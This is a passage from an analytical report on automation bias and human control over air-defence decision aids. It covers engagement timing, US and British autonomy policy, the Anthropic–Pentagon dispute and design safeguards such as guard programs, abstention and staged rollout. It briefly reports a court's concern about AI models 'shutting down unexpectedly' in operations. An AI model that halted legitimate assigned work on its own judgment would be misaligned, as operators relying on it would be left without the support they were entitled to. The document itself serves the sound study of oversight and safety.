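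Those participants made better decisions both before and after seeing the recommendation, and were better at recognising when the aid would fail. Their trust also matched the aid's reliability more closely. But the comparison group never saw the background information, so the benefit may have come from knowing more rather than from the order in which they saw it. Participants also had no time limit, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

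The effect of training people on an aid's failures is harder to assess, because none of these experiments compared groups with and without such training. Dixon and colleagues' students knew which error to expect and had 20 practice trials, but those with the false-alarm-prone aid still performed worse than students with no aid. Schuler's participants did adapt as they learned the result of each trial, accepting some loss of accuracy to give more attention to a second task. Practice with feedback can therefore change behaviour, but people may use what they learn to save effort rather than catch more errors.

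### From the laboratory to combat

No lives were at risk in these experiments, and real danger could make people either more or less willing to follow an aid. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. Kahn and colleagues suggest that a fast-moving battle could have the opposite effect, because officers who feel they are too slow may leave more of the decision to software.

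Operators in combat have relied on decision aids both too little and too much. The Vincennes crew acted against accurate altitude data, while Patriot crews in 2003 worked in a culture of trusting the system. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, raises the possibility that risk could alter how trust affects compliance and reliance. If it does, a trust score from a safe simulator may poorly predict what the same person would do under fire.

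Responsibility is just as hard to reproduce in an experiment. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. An operator who expects such blame may hesitate to fire when an aid advises it. But operators can also be blamed for holding fire, as the captain of USS Stark was, and may have to live with the deaths of shipmates. An experiment that awards points for correct answers cannot show how a person would weigh those two fears.

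How often people see the aid make mistakes may matter even more. Students in Dixon and colleagues' study saw 32 errors in 80 trials, and the screen showed them after each trial whether their own answer was right. Scielzo and Lin's pilots also learned the truth after every decision. An aid that missed one missile in ten would have missed about one in the whole 2003 campaign, so most Patriot crews would never have seen it miss.

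Crews therefore have few chances to learn caution from experience. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. So the laboratory results may understate how heavily a crew would rely on an aid that had been right for months, and how unprepared it would be for the aid's first serious mistake.

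## How much of the decision should stay with a person?

A crew may have final authority over whether to fire even if it has never seen its decision aid fail. The usefulness of that authority depends partly on how long the crew has to decide.

### Seconds to decide

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship cannot see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. A standard approximation, which allows for the slight bending of the waves in the air, is

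distance in km ≈ 4.12 · ( √radar height + √missile height )

with both heights in metres. A radar 15 metres above the sea first sees a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives 84 seconds later.

The equipment uses up much of that time. Suppose that:

- The radar sweeps the horizon every 4 seconds and needs three detections to start a track, which takes up to 12 seconds.
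- Software takes another 5 seconds to challenge the track by IFF, label it and display it.
- The ship needs 5 seconds to launch after an order. Its own missile averages 600 metres a second and must hit the incoming one at least 3 kilometres away.

The incoming missile is 3 kilometres away after 74 seconds, so the order to fire must come by 64 seconds. The label appeared at 17 seconds, so a person has 47 seconds to decide. But a captain would want time for a second shot in case the first misses. If it takes 5 seconds to see whether the first shot missed, the first order must come by 41 seconds, which leaves the person only 24 seconds.

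| Situation | Horizon to impact | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s, one shot | 84 s | 47 s |
| Same, with time for a second shot | 84 s | 24 s |
| Four such missiles together, one person deciding | 84 s | 6 s each |
| One missile at 900 m/s, one shot | 28 s | None |

For the faster missile, the label appears about two seconds after the last useful moment to fire. If the radar fails to detect a missile on one of the first sweeps, the crew lose another four seconds.

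Raising the radar gives people far more time than faster software could. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres can detect the same missile 235 kilometres away, giving about 13 minutes' warning, if it can distinguish the missile from wave echoes. The time a person has to decide therefore depends partly on where commanders put their sensors and whether those sensors work.

Crews usually have longer to decide about an aircraft than about a missile. USS Stark's crew tracked the Mirage for nine minutes before the aircraft fired, the captain of USS Vincennes had nearly four minutes, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one. People made fatal mistakes in all three cases, so more time alone would not have been enough to prevent them.

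### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A person must approve each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but can only veto shots in its automatic mode, which is a form of supervisory control. A commander can also set limits in advance on where, when and against what kind of target the software may act, and then take no part in individual shots.

A person who must approve a decision is often said to be "in the loop", and one who can veto it "on the loop", but these terms aren't settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Patriot battery can move from one category to another when its crew changes a setting.

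Approval and a veto differ most when the person is late, distracted or confused. If nobody responds, a system that needs approval holds fire and risks a miss, while a system with a veto fires and risks a false alarm. With six seconds per missile, the person will not respond to some in time, so choosing between approval and a veto largely means choosing which error to risk.

The choice should also depend on whether anyone can undo the action.

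| Action | If it is a mistake | Time available | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing the radar at another contact | The next cycle can correct it | Seconds | Limits set in advance |
| Switching on a silent radar | The enemy may already have located the ship | Usually minutes | Approval |
| Readying decoys or a launcher | Cheap to reverse | Seconds to minutes | Veto |
| Firing at a contact that may have people aboard | Rarely reversible | Usually a minute or more | Approval |
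| Firing at a fast missile close to the ship | Rarely reversible | Seconds | Limits set in advance, with a veto |

Readying a launcher is easy to reverse only if it cannot cause a launch. In 2003, readying a Patriot battery's launcher did cause one, which killed Lieutenant White. The last two rows of the table also assume that the crew know which kind of contact they face, but White's F/A-18 and the jet that USS Gettysburg shot down were both labelled as missiles.

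For that reason, a limit on target type is only as reliable as the software that identifies the target. Limits on area and time don't depend on that identification. If a commander forbids automatic fire in a certain sector while friendly jets are due back, the rule protects them even when the software mistakes one for a missile. But the enemy can attack through the same sector, and flight plans change. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, commanders gave some of the strike jets new tasks in flight.

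Requiring approval can do harm even when there is time for it, because people sometimes reject correct advice. In the earlier example, software labels nine missiles and 41 friendly aircraft hostile over a month. If a reviewer stops 80 per cent of the wrong attacks and 5 per cent of the right ones, approval prevents about 33 mistaken attacks and lets through half a missile on average. If missing a missile is ten times as bad as a mistaken attack, that harm is equivalent to about five mistaken attacks. In a month with 414 missiles, the same reviewer would still prevent 33 mistaken attacks but would let through about 21 missiles, equivalent to 207 mistaken attacks. A good reviewer would become less inclined to reject the software's advice as the number of missiles grew, but would have to notice the increase quickly.

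### What the American rules cover

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was issued in 2012 and last had a major revision in 2023. It requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In an announcement, the department said the directive was meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

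The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, who in 2023 ran the Pentagon office responsible for it and who co-wrote the aircraft identification experiments described earlier, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Autonomous weapons normally need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. Supervised systems are exempt from this review if they defend a crewed ship or base against missiles that arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for people to handle. That describes much of what Aegis and Patriot do in their automatic modes. Exempt systems must still meet the directive's design and testing rules.

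A Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, "a human operator has always been in the loop". This seems to conflict with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive never makes clear what level of human judgement is appropriate or who decides. Outsiders can also learn little from past decisions because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the policy.

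The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They are right about a separate program that gives a headquarters a list of targets. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use software to track, identify and rank targets for an operator. Patriot's labelling software therefore falls within the policy as part of the weapon, while a program doing similar work on another computer may not, even though the operator could face the same label and deadline in both cases.

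The details above describe the directive's 2023 text, and the policy may have changed since. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The memorandum also orders the military to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and warned that an enemy might cause such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026).

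Congress was considering changes of its own in June:

- **House.** A committee's draft of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to AI that supports or materially influences decisions about force, including software that recommends engagements. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.
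- **Senate.** Another committee's draft would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS reports that it doesn't spell out what that judgement would look like.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the whole software-run chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would cover the decision aids, but it might also cover a radar scheduler whose mistakes last a few seconds. The House wording seems better suited to sensing because it is based on what the software influences.

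### British policy and the law of war

British policy already covers decision aids, through JSP 936. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the government's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which a person can provide by supervising the system in real time or by setting its limits beforehand. British policy therefore allows about as much scope for automatic fire against missiles as US policy does. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, identifies three different policy wordings among Australia's partners, all based on the same law.

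That law binds the people who attack, whatever software they use. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Britain has joined it, and the United States has not but accepts the basic rules on distinction and precaution as customary law. Distinction means directing attacks only at military targets. Precaution means that those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be civilian. The protocol counts violence in defence as an attack, so a ship's crew firing at an aircraft they fear have these duties too.

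The protocol does not say that a person must approve each shot. Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential for complying with the law. A government that relies on limits set in advance would answer that its commanders used their judgement when they set those limits. Less checking is feasible in 24 seconds than in four minutes, but a commander who could have arranged for a second sensor or a working radio can less credibly claim that more checking wasn't feasible.

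These duties give a friendly fighter crew little protection. Their aircraft is not a civilian object, so mistakenly shooting it down does not in itself breach the rule of distinction. The crew depends instead on rules of engagement, safety standards and policies like Directive 3000.09, so they have particular reason to care whether those policies cover decision aids.

### People made most of the fatal decisions

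The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. Many want a person to make each decision to use force. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the Senate provisions, says lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Gallego worries that removing people from the decision would make it easier to kill, and therefore easier to go to war.

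People decided to fire at Iran Air 655, the two Black Hawks, Flight 752 and the Tornado, so a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing in those cases. Approval can still prevent mistakes, but the public record leaves out most of the cases where it did. Someone could also believe on moral grounds that only a person may choose to kill, even if software made fewer mistakes, though they would then have to accept some additional deaths.

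Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that approval can become a formality because a decision aid narrows the operator's choice by filtering and ranking the evidence first, and its recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure. Clark similarly points out that the traditional planning process involved many specialists who could check each other's work. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That is about one every 86 seconds, although many people were presumably reviewing them at once.

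The Tornado case fits this argument well, since the crew's IFF check added almost no new evidence. The Vincennes case fits less well, because accurate altitude data was available and the crew's own reports misled the captain. Most of the technical failures the IAPS memo describes come from experiments with frontier models, so they show how an aid could mislead a reviewer but not how often this happens in combat. Among its remedies, the memo proposes that people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. That may be practical for a target list prepared over several hours, but a ship's crew with six seconds for each missile could not do it.

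One argument for leaving less of the decision to a person is that software may make fewer mistakes than a frightened crew. NSPM-11 claims that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but offers no evidence. The Vincennes case gives the claim some support, since software reading the ship's own data would not have concluded that the airliner was diving, though it might still have accepted the false military IFF code. But the Patriot software mislabelled the Tornado by itself, and near Tehran a program using the misaligned launcher's data would have had the same wrong information as the operator.

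Counting human mistakes in these accidents cannot settle whether people or machines make safer decisions. People made most of the fatal mistakes partly because armed forces gave them most of the decisions, and the error rates needed for a fair comparison are not public.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University usefully distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A ballistic missile's path follows physical laws, but whether an approaching jet will attack depends on its pilot, and there is much less reliable data for learning to predict that. The case for letting software act alone is therefore much stronger for intercepting a confirmed ballistic missile than for judging a pilot's intentions. Neither kind of prediction helps if interference makes a friendly jet look like a ballistic missile.

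### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over whether AI is reliable enough to fire weapons by itself reached the American courts. Anthropic, which develops Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February and in March designated the company a national security supply chain risk. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards.

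The courts ruled differently under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering its options.

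Anthropic and the Pentagon both appealed to reliability, but they feared different failures. Anthropic said AI was not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons. The appeals court's majority accepted the Pentagon's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. In air defence, software could shoot down a friendly aircraft by acting wrongly or let a missile through because it stopped working. A model could easily have both faults. NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, which covers both kinds of failure.

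The appeals court decided that the Pentagon's designation was reasonable, which is a separate question from how often Claude would misidentify a target. The reported arguments include no error rate for either kind of failure. Claude is also a general-purpose model that works largely with text, so evidence about it would be of little use in judging a network that classifies radar returns.

The dispute is also relevant to decision aids. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite reports that Claude is part of Maven Smart System, a targeting program from the software company Palantir. Much like Directive 3000.09, Anthropic's refusal covered autonomous weapons but not this kind of advisory work. If people approve the system's recommendations with little checking, advice differs little from autonomy in practice.

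### What a person needs in order to refuse

A person can correct a decision aid only if they have enough time, evidence from another source, the skill to interpret that evidence and the authority to reject the aid's advice.

A person deciding whether to fire needs at least enough time to check the contact. If a radio call and a reasonable wait for an answer take 20 seconds, an operator with 24 seconds can make one call about one contact. If four missiles are approaching, the same operator cannot check each one, and a rule requiring approval for each would be a formality. Commanders who know this beforehand can add a person, move a sensor forward or set limits for automatic fire, and if they do none of these, they have accepted that the checks will not be done.

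A human reviewer can catch more of the software's errors by checking separate evidence. Suppose software wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft hostile, and a reviewer with separate evidence approves 1 in 20 of those errors. Then 1 friendly aircraft in 20,000 would be attacked by mistake. If the reviewer sees only the software's label, the figure stays close to 1 in 1,000. Adding reviewers helps little if they all look at the same data. Early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military site, reportedly because the data was out of date. It is unclear whether software proposed that target, but anyone who checked it only against the same records would have found no reason to object.

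CSET recommends qualifying examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification for units that use decision aids. It also wants commanders to set when, where and in what context a unit may use an aid, and each unit to have an officer who reports AI incidents. These proposals are sensible, but they rest on analysis rather than a trial showing that they reduce errors. Trainers can test whether a crew catches errors by planting wrong labels in an exercise. If the crew accept all 30 of 30 planted labels, the rule of three suggests that they would catch fewer than about 10 per cent of similar errors in service.

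An operator must be able to stop an attack without first having to persuade anyone else. In the Gettysburg incident, radio warnings did not lead to a prompt order to hold fire. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates or recommends the target. That could make the person check more carefully, but it would be unfair if they had only six seconds and a single label to go on. It could also distort their judgement if a commander punished them for wrongly overruling the computer but not for wrongly following it, because they would then seldom overrule it.

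## Which design features follow from the severity of failure?

An operator with 24 seconds to accept or reject a recommendation can do little about an aid's weaknesses. Designers, who don't face that deadline, can make the aid display its uncertainty, request help or block a mistaken shot. Each of these features takes up some of the crew's time or attention, and designers can justify taking up more when a mistake could do more harm.

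Engineers usually want machines to fail harmlessly. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a faulty train that comes to a halt. Air defence has no equivalent, because a ship that holds fire whenever its software fails won't shoot down friendly aircraft but may be defenceless against missiles. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as a safe failure for each task and situation.

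Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have tried to work out what that means for weapons decisions. A poster by Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021), *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, sorts the remedies into four groups:

- **Inherently safe design:** models that designers can understand, without irrelevant inputs.
- **Safety reserves:** extra effort on training and on checking the training data.
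- **Safe failure:** manual overrides, and software that recognises its own problems.
- **Procedural safeguards:** audits, training and warnings while the aid is in service.

The poster lists ideas but reports no tests of them. Cruz and colleagues, students at the same school, looked for specific hazards. They divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the result, then worked through three scenarios: a ballistic missile heading for the United States, a drone swarm near a destroyer and an attack on an airfield. They listed 29 ways an aid or its users could fail. In the airfield scenario, a strategic-level aid recommends dealing with enemy bombers while the airfield's own aid gives priority to cruise missiles, and nobody has planned for the disagreement.

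The student team used its own judgement to rate the overall risk as moderate in the missile scenario and high in the other two. It called the probability of the airfield problem low in one passage and medium-high in another. The list of failures is more useful than the ratings because a designer can check a new aid against it.

### Showing what works and what is unknown

An aid may fail to notice a fault elsewhere in the system. The watch on USS Gettysburg had a similar problem when it did not know that its IFF was faulty. A health display would show whether each sensor and identification function was working, degraded or off.

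IFF is hard to monitor because a broken interrogator and a silent transponder look the same on the screen. The aid could test the interrogator on aircraft that the crew already know are friendly, such as a helicopter that has just left the deck. If a working set gets replies from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft, and the failures are independent, the chance that three in a row don't reply is about eight in a million. After three known friends in a row fail to reply, the display should show a fault and the aid should stop treating silence as evidence of a threat. All three aircraft might instead have the wrong code, but the aid should respond the same way because silence would still be poor evidence of a threat.

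The evidence for a health display comes mainly from accidents, so it is hard to estimate how many errors one would prevent. The display must also avoid false warnings, or operators may switch it off, as happened with the missile alarm on USS Stark.

An aid also needs an "unknown" label separate from "hostile". In 2003 a Tornado met Patriot's criteria for a missile partly because Patriot received no IFF reply from it. A designer can instead require positive evidence of a threat before the aid labels anything hostile, and have a missing reply prompt a radio call or another look.

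The aid must keep tracking an object even when it cannot tell what the object is. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept changing her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The software never worked out her path, though the car needed to avoid her under any of those labels.

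An "unknown" label delays the crew's response. If a missile stays unknown for 20 of the crew's 24 seconds, they have four left. Designers need a rule for contacts that are still unknown at the last moment when the crew can act, and in setting it they again choose between risking a miss and risking a false alarm.

Crews can also give too much weight to evidence that is old or that they have counted twice. The aid can label each item with its time and source. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second could be 10 kilometres from where it was 40 seconds ago, so the display could draw a circle with a 10-kilometre radius around that old position. If two symbols come from the same radar, the aid should count them as one piece of evidence. On Gettysburg, the IFF equipment sometimes showed old replies, and a visible timestamp might have exposed them. But showing all this for 50 tracks at once would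 overwhelm the crew.

### Asking the crews of radar aircraft

*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators* (Bung Tidblom and Jansson, 2021), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, examines how AI could help crews cope with that amount of information. Bung Tidblom and Jansson worked with the defence company Saab on airborne early warning and control (AEW&C) aircraft, which do a similar job to the US Navy's E-2.

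The students held five interviews with operators and engineers, then watched three sessions in a training simulator. Three trained operators ran the mission, and a Saab employee played the fighter pilot. In the second session, the students added two events without telling the operators. Small boats sped from a ship towards an island, and activity near a harbour suggested smuggling. After each session, the students interviewed the fighter controller and the surveillance operator about their workload and what they needed to know.

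From this they designed eight AI functions, four for each role, and showed them to six operators. They considered four the most promising: a "talk-translation" tool, a timeline, a tool for recognising formations, and one for detecting unusual behaviour.

The thesis also offers guidelines for planning, designing and evaluating AI functions. Designers should choose the simplest model that explains the data and tell users how often it may be wrong. The display should show the most important information first and let the operator open the details. This is a sensible way to present the age and source of evidence. The display should also offer choices rather than one optimal answer. The students warn that predictions can create a false sense of safety and strengthen what an operator already believes, as a prediction of an attack could have done on USS Vincennes.

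These functions existed only as drawings and slides, so the operators could judge whether they looked useful but not how often they would be wrong. The lack of a finished function also meant that the evaluation guidelines got little use. All the users came from Sweden and worked for the same organisation. The study is good evidence of where these operators struggle, but weak evidence that AI would reduce their mistakes.

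### Passing doubtful contacts to a person

An aid can abstain from labelling a contact and pass it to a person instead. To do this well, it needs calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90 per cent of the labels it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be right.

If hostile contacts were more common in training than they are in service, engineers can correct the scores:

corrected odds = reported odds · (real hostile-to-friendly ratio / ratio in training)

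In the earlier example, this correction lowers the reported chance of a missile from 99 per cent to about 2 per cent. But somebody must supply the real ratio and keep it up to date, because a mistake in it distorts every score. High scores are also hard to check, because by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 contacts without an error to show that scores of 99.9 per cent are justified.

Suppose an aid examines 1,000 contacts (all figures invented):

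- It is at least 99 per cent confident about 700 of them, and wrong about 2.
- It is 90 to 99 per cent confident about 200, and wrong about 10.
- It is less than 90 per cent confident about 100, and wrong about 28.

One operator with separate evidence checks the referred contacts, taking two minutes for each and getting 2 per cent of them wrong. If the operator has no time to check one, the aid's best guess stands.

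| Aid refers contacts | Referrals | Errors at 100 contacts an hour | Errors at 200 contacts an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Below 90% confidence | 100 | 14 | 14 |
| Below 99% confidence | 300 | 8 | 24 |

At the slower pace, raising the threshold from 90 to 99 per cent avoids six more errors but takes up all of the operator's time. At the faster pace, it would require two hours of checking every hour. Half of the referred contacts, including about half of the most doubtful ones, would then go unchecked, and there would be more errors than with the lower threshold. The threshold that works best on a quiet day may therefore not work best during an attack.

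Putting the most doubtful contacts first would cut those 24 errors to about 13. Referring everything would not improve on that, even if the operator had unlimited time, because the aid is more accurate than the operator on the easy contacts. With a 2 per cent error rate, the operator would make 20 errors in 1,000 contacts.

A decision aid should rank contacts for human review by how severe a mistake would be as well as how doubtful the identification is. If a contact labelled hostile has a 2 per cent chance of being an airliner with 200 people aboard, firing at it would kill four people on average, assuming the shot killed everyone aboard. If another has a 50 per cent chance of being a friendly drone, firing at it would probably kill nobody. The operator should therefore review the possible airliner first.

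The example may overstate the operator's accuracy. Kroll and Berzins (2022) warn in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that human supervisors often fail as a safeguard because they confuse the machine's modes, depend on it too much, tire of its alarms or lose skills they no longer practise. If the operator got 10 per cent of checks wrong instead of 2, referring contacts below 90 per cent would leave 22 errors instead of 14.

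### Inputs unlike the training examples

Confidence scores offer little protection against errors on objects unlike any in the training data. A separate program can measure how much each input differs from the training examples and flag those that differ too much.

In the earlier example of 41,000 friendly flights, the 410 flights of a new kind caused 41 false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of the new flights and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of the familiar ones. If the software's errors are spread evenly among the new flights, about eight false alarms remain, but the crew have to examine 734 flagged flights, about 24 a day over a month. That is probably worth doing if the aid would otherwise recommend firing, but excessive if it only decides where the radar looks next.

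An enemy can defeat such a detector by looking familiar. In one scenario from Cruz and colleagues, harmless drone swarms repeatedly approach a ship until its software learns to ignore them. Then an armed swarm of about the same size attacks. The detector would find nothing unusual about it, so the crew would need a rule based on what any swarm could do at that distance, even if the earlier ones were harmless.

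Johnson (2022), in *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids*, wants software to monitor its own limits, an ability she calls metacognition. The aid would detect an unfamiliar situation or predict its own failure, then alert the operators and return control to them.

Her slides report no test of this, but they include a related student experiment. Three machine learning models predicted whether a ship with a laser would defeat a drone swarm, and were right in 77 to 97 per cent of simulated test battles, depending on the model and tactic. When the ship shot at armed drones first, it won 89 per cent of all the simulated battles. Always predicting a win would therefore have been right about 89 per cent of the time, but one model was right only 79 per cent of the time. A program that predicts failure should beat that kind of simple guess before anyone relies on it.

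### A simpler check that can block a shot

A guard is a simple program that checks a more complex one and can override it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that must stay inside a permitted area. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone leaves and steer it back, without knowing why the AI went wrong. Auto GCAS protects a jet from hitting the ground in much the same way.

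An air defence guard program could block a shot into a sector where friendly jets are due, or at a track that began at a civil airport around the time of a scheduled departure. Engineers can read and test every rule in such a program. The rules still need care. The airliner shot down by the Vincennes had left 27 minutes late, so a rule that allowed only a short delay could have missed it.

Two checks are much less useful if they depend on the same faulty track. Suppose an aid recommends firing at 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000, and a guard fails to stop 1 in 100 of those mistakes. If the failures are independent, 1 friendly aircraft in 100,000 gets past both. But suppose a fifth of the aid's mistakes come from bad tracks that always mislead the guard too:

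1/1,000 · (0.2 + 0.8 · 1/100) ≈ 1 in 4,800

That is about 20 times worse. Improving the guard's rules would hardly help, because even a guard that stopped all other mistakes would let through 1 in 5,000. If Iran's account of Flight 752 is right, the misaligned launcher's data would have misled a guard in the same way.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that there is no feasible way to show that two systems fail independently, since some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Giving the guard its own sensor is still worthwhile, but multiplying the two failure rates does not give a reliable estimate of how often both will fail.

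A guard may also block a shot at a real missile. Nuclear power stations reduce a similar problem by putting a limiting system between normal control and emergency shutdown, so that shutdown is rarely necessary. An air defence system could likewise check the target with a different sensor before blocking a shot. Commanders would need a quick way to lift the block during an attack.

### When links and sensors fail

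As equipment fails, an aid should make weaker claims and stop offering advice it can no longer support:

- **IFF unreliable.** The aid gives silence no weight and recommends firing at a possible aircraft only on other evidence. Identifying a real threat may take longer.
- **Data link down.** It marks the last positions received over the link as old, then removes them. The crew see fewer contacts.
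- **Radar coverage reduced.** It marks the gap. When coverage returns, it labels newly visible contacts unknown, since they may have been there for some time. On Gettysburg, full coverage had returned shortly before the ship fired.
- **Labelling software failed.** Conventional software continues to build tracks, and people identify them. This is slower, so the crew may have to concentrate on the closest contacts.

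Fully manual work is seldom a realistic fallback. At three minutes per track, one operator would need two and a half hours to build 50 tracks by hand. The crew would also be using rarely practised skills while already dealing with other faults.

Extra modes can cause mistakes, as they did in 2003 when an officer readied the Patriot launchers. An aid should therefore have few modes and announce every change. It should also wait until a faulty link has worked steadily for a while before using it again. Otherwise, it could switch back and forth between modes during an engagement. Crews need to practise each fallback, which takes time from other training.

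### Introducing an aid in stages

Armed forces can limit the harm from an unproven aid by increasing its influence gradually. At first, the aid labels live contacts without showing the crew, and analysts later compare the labels with flight records. It then advises the crew, and eventually it may act within limits. Cruz and colleagues likewise expected early aids only to make recommendations.

Commanders should base any increase in an aid's authority on its recorded errors. Suppose they let it advise once testers have shown that its false-hostile rate is below 1 in 1,000, and let it act once testers have shown that the rate is below 1 in 41,000. If the aid makes no errors, testers need about 3,000 independent friendly contacts for the first step and 123,000 for the second. At 100 contacts a day, they would reach the first number after a month and the second after more than three years. Testing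 takes longer if the same aircraft keep returning, and a major update to the aid should restart at least part of the count.

Silent running tests how the aid performs with real equipment. Kroll and Berzins argue that performance in service is necessarily lower than in the laboratory, since no data set covers everything that can happen. But silent running cannot be used to measure automation bias, because the crew have no advice to follow. During the advisory stage, analysts should record how often the crew accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. They will need exercises and replays to measure misses.

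Near misses can provide a warning before anyone dies. Bloomfield and Rushby describe monitoring how often a self-driving car comes within a metre of a pedestrian. For an aid that labels aircraft, analysts could count every friendly aircraft it labelled hostile, even for a few seconds. If the count rises, commanders should move the aid back a stage.

Bloomfield and Rushby also explain how a record of failure-free operation can justify wider use. With no other information, 10,000 hours without a failure give about even odds of completing another 10,000. If engineers were already 95 per cent confident that the system had no faults, the same record would make another 100,000 failure-free hours likely. But that confidence must come from understanding the design, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. The argument therefore works better for a simple guard than for the neural network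 it checks. They also accept a critic's point that the earliest users face the most risk. In air defence, the people exposed to that early risk include friendly aircrews and airline passengers nearby.

### One aid for the radar, another for the weapons

Designers should set these requirements for each task, because a single product can do several tasks and the severity of failure can differ greatly between them. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions*, Burns, Collier and colleagues (2021) divided a naval engagement into 28 functions to match AI methods to them.

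Consider two aids on the same ship. One chooses where the radar looks every 2.5 seconds, and the other recommends whether to fire. Judged only by the worst outcome, a mistake by either would be catastrophic under the American safety standard, since a badly pointed radar could miss the missile that sinks the ship. The aids differ in how often one mistake leads to a death:

allowed error rate = allowed fatal accidents / (decisions · chance that an error is fatal)

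Suppose the navy would accept one fatal accident from each aid in every 10,000 hours of use, and the ship meets ten friendly aircraft an hour. These figures and the chances of death below are invented.

| | Redirects the radar | Recommends firing; operator has separate evidence | Recommends firing; operator sees only the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in 10,000 hours | 14.4 million | 100,000 | 100,000 |
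| Chance that an error is fatal | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | Nearly certain |
| Allowed error rate | 1 in 144 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Error-free trials to show it | 432 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| Time to collect them | 18 minutes | 1,500 hours | 30,000 hours |

Separate evidence for the operator makes the firing aid's target 20 times easier to meet. The 18-minute figure for the radar aid is too optimistic, because successive radar cycles are much alike and testers would need to sample many different situations. The aid's low estimated chance of a fatal error also assumes that the next cycle corrects most mistakes. If the aid failed to search the same sector for ten cycles, a missile flying at 300 metres a second would travel 7.5 kilometres unseen. A fixed limit on how long any sector can go unsearched would prevent this.

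| Feature | Redirects the radar | Recommends firing |
|---|---|---|
| System health | Adjusts the schedule and shows the fault | Withdraws any recommendation that depends on the faulty equipment |
| Unknown contacts | Get more radar time | Need positive evidence of a threat before a firing recommendation |
| Age and source | Old tracks get another look | Appear beside every recommendation |
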